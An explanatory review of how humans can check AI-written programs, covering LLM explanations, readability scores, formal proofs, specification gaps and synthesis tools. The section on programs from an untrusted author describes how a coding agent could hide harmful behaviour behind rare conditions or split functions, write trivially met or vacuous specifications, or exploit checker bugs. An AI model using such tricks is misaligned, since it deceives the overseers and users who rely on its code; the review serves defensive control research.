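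*LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readable rules help people understand a task. An inductive logic programming system learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit. Its strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates one location from the other seven provides 0.54 bits on average.

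Language models then explained the learned programs in plain English. For two of the three lessons, Ai and colleagues chose explanations from runs in which the language models were not given the names of the relations the system had invented. In those runs, the language models inferred what the rules did from the code and a general description of circuits. This is some evidence that people could recover the meaning of unlabelled rules, at least in small programs.

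The trial divided 144 people, recruited online, into three groups. All three practised on circuits and received feedback:

| Group | People | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-learning | 40 | None |
| Language model | 62 | Written by a language model |
| Expert | 42 | Short, written by an expert |

Everyone then answered 15 questions, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes and searching a sorted list. The same strategy works for all three. Ai and colleagues scored each answer by how informative the chosen test was compared with the most informative test available.

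The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three topics (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41), but a modest benefit could still exist. By a rough calculation, groups of 40 and 62 people give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Ai and colleagues also looked separately at the 56 people who had started well. On circuits, those with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than either of the other groups. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The language model's explanations gave these people no advantage over learning alone, even though other language models had rated such explanations above hand-written templates from earlier studies. For one lesson, some highly rated explanations ignored the structure of the circuit and had to be removed by hand.

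Earlier studies in the same line of research found that logic programs, or explanations based on them, improved people's performance. One also found that explanations become counterproductive when they are harder to follow than the problem itself. These studies don't directly measure whether an auditor can find a fault in a program, because the participants were learning to do a task. But they are a reason not to treat a language model's approval of an explanation as proof that people will understand it.

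### Scoring programs for readability

Studies with people are expensive, so Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed an automated substitute. They point out that a neural network is also a program, written in a language for adding layers and nodes, so a policy is not interpretable just because it is a program. Their score has four steps:

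1. A language model explains the program in ordinary words, without going through it line by line.
2. Another checks the explanation for programming jargon.
3. Another tries five times to rebuild the program from the explanation alone.
4. The score is how closely the best attempt behaves like the original, from 0 to 1.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs they knew were hard to read. Some were winning entries in a contest for obscure C code, and others were strategies for a simple war game, padded with lines that did not affect play. They added 10 or 23 lines to machine-written strategies and 38 or 71 to human-written ones. Scores fell as the programs became more obscure, so extra code that does nothing can still make a program harder to explain.

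The score depends on what the language model has learned, so a program that GPT-4 could explain in 2023 might still confuse a person. Bashir and colleagues consider studies with people the gold standard. They also warn against training systems to maximise the score, because the explanations could become a code for passing the program from one model to the other.

For alignment, a more serious problem is that the score measures typical behaviour. If a program does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 situations, a copy built from an explanation that omits this could still match the original 99.99% of the time.

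### From a specification to a checked proof

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that AI agents leave people with a poor understanding of the programs they write. He gives this as one reason why engineers have become interested in formal verification. Checking a program that sets the dose for a medical pump could take four steps:

1. **Specification.** People state exactly what must be true: for every whole number that someone requests, the dose is between 0 and 10.
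2. **Program.** The first version is "if the request is above 10, give 10; otherwise, give the request".
3. **Proof.** A person or an AI system tries to prove that the program always meets the specification. If the request is above 10, the dose is 10, which is allowed. Otherwise the dose equals the request, which could be −5, so the proof fails. After the author adds a rule that turns negative requests into 0, all the cases work.
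4. **Checker.** A small program confirms that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean contain a checker of this kind, called a kernel.

Tests with requests of 3, 8 and 50 would not have revealed the mistake. The finished proof covers every whole number. People can rely on it without reading it or trusting its author, but they still have to trust the specification, the checker, and the mathematical model of how the programming language or machine behaves.

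### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs of this kind used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted them. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

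Fuzzing tools run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. They can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ inputs of just 100 bytes. Anthropic and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into specifications that cover every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs would exit normally on all such inputs, and the work took a few weeks.

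The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives an average of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody could read all of these proofs, but the Rocq kernel can check them. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

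These results are weaker than the proof for seL4, which shows that the kernel meets a detailed specification, not only that it doesn't crash. The new proofs also cover only the tested entry points, so the libraries may have bugs elsewhere. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory on a model of Linux and a RISC-V chip.

Claude's proofs cover the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86, a much more widely used type of chip whose instructions are harder to model. However, Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the part people must still trust is very large, because it includes the models of the chip and the operating system. He wants engineers to stop calling software "formally verified"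 and instead name the properties they have proved.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (early 2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with Lean proofs. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they did find two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover.

### When nobody can write the specification

A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about software that breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, which rarely causes a failure that automated tools can detect. To prove that a program follows such a rule, someone must first write it down, and this is much easier for some rules than for others:

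| Property | What the specification must describe |
|---|---|
| The program never crashes on an input under 64 MB | The machine and the operating system |
| It handles a compressed file correctly | The file format |
| It never recommends two drugs that a certain table lists as dangerous together | The table |
| Its advice never harms a patient | Harm, and how every possible patient would respond |

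The second property is harder to prove than the first, but compressed files have published standards. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that Linux's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's standard. The third property is easy to state, but a proof would not show whether a dangerous pair was missing from the table. The last property is the gap in Skalse's medical example. Specifying it would require a definition of harm and a model of human biology, and the specification would have to cover patients who misread the advice or left out a symptom.

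Many of the properties that matter for alignment resemble the last one. For example, whether a program deceives its users depends on what they believe, which is not a variable in the code. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) makes the general point that engineers need a property to verify before they can verify anything. He teaches TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and is sceptical of claims that formal methods will solve the problems of AI-written software.

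A checked proof can be worthless if its specification is empty. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes how this can happen when a language model writes code with proofs. The model might omit any condition on the result, or write one that does not refer to the requirements. A simple automated check can catch both. But the model could also require the result to be "valid" and define `valid(x)` as true for every x. Someone has to read the definition and compare it with what people wanted to catch this.

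Engineers who use AI to write proofs report that specification is now most of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that its staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until human auditors could read them. Readability therefore still matters, but more for the specification than for the program.

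The specification is easier to get when an older program already defines the right behaviour. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports translating code from Rocq to Lean and proving the translations correct. Theorem's staff wrote one generator that produced the specification for every translation, and they estimate that the whole process was 350 times faster than manual verification. However, a coding agent could not make an opaque neural network safe by translating it into an exactly equivalent program, because the program would have the same faults.

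### Programs from an untrusted author

A coding agent might add unwanted behaviour on purpose. It could make the behaviour depend on a rare condition or spread it over several functions that look harmless on their own. Readers and ordinary tests could easily miss either trick, especially if the agent also wrote the tests.

It is much harder to fool a proof checker about a property that someone else has specified. If the checker accepts the proof for the medical pump, no rare condition in the code can raise the dose above 10. But the program could meet this specification and still give a dose of 0 to every patient at one hospital. An auditor could rule this out by also requiring that two patients who differ only in their hospital always get the same dose. Each such requirement covers only a difference that somebody thought of, so the auditor would still have to read the program to look for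 others.

Independence matters for every part of the check. An agent that writes both the program and the specification can choose requirements that its program trivially meets. An agent could also look for a bug in the checker. Keles notes that people already consider this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs. A second, independently written checker would reduce the risk.

Auditors could ask another AI system to review the code, but two similar models might overlook the same trick. Proofs and AI reviews seem to catch different bugs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of parts of a blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had not found. These bugs were presumably accidental, so they do not show how well either method would work against an author trying to hide something.

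Developers can also limit what a program is able to do, for example by cutting off its network access or giving it a fixed list of actions, like the treatments in Skalse's example. A hidden rule could still make the program select a bad action from the list.

### Tools that build programs from specifications

Developers can avoid relying on a language model for some tasks by using a symbolic synthesis tool. Such a tool searches for a program that meets a formal specification, and it is built to return only correct ones. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared leading tools of this kind with two language models. One was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-5:

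| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | Qwen | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers that respond to a stream of inputs | 433 | 396 | 50 | 229 |
| Short functions within a given grammar | 148 | 137 | 96 | 143 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 102 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 39 | 41 |

The symbolic tools did far better on controllers and about as well as GPT-5 on the other tasks. They were also faster than GPT-5 on all four tasks, even though they ran on ordinary processors. GPT-5 was at a disadvantage in that it had a single attempt at each problem, while Qwen could keep trying. Neither model received feedback on why an attempt had failed. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so a current coding agent that could use the checker's feedback would probably solve more problems.

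The controller problems show how a trivial design can satisfy a loose specification. A traffic-light controller, for example, might have to ensure that two lights are never green together and that every waiting car eventually gets a green light. A design that keeps all the lights red meets the first requirement but not the second. A design that freezes could pass both, because the checker examines only runs that continue forever, and a frozen system has none. Egolf and colleagues used a checker setting that rejects designs that freeze.

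The checker also caught less obvious mistakes. In the format that suited it best, GPT-5 wrote 40 controllers that were grammatically correct but violated the specification. But GPT-5 also solved ten short-function problems that the symbolic tool could not, so developers could run both and accept any answer that passes the checker.

These tools need a complete formal specification, and the programs they produce are small. GPT-5's solutions to the protocol problems averaged about 70 tokens. Most of the game and control programs that coding agents have written had no such specification, only a score to maximise. A synthesis tool could still build a small part with exact requirements, such as the rules that keep a pump's dose within limits, while a coding agent wrote the rest.
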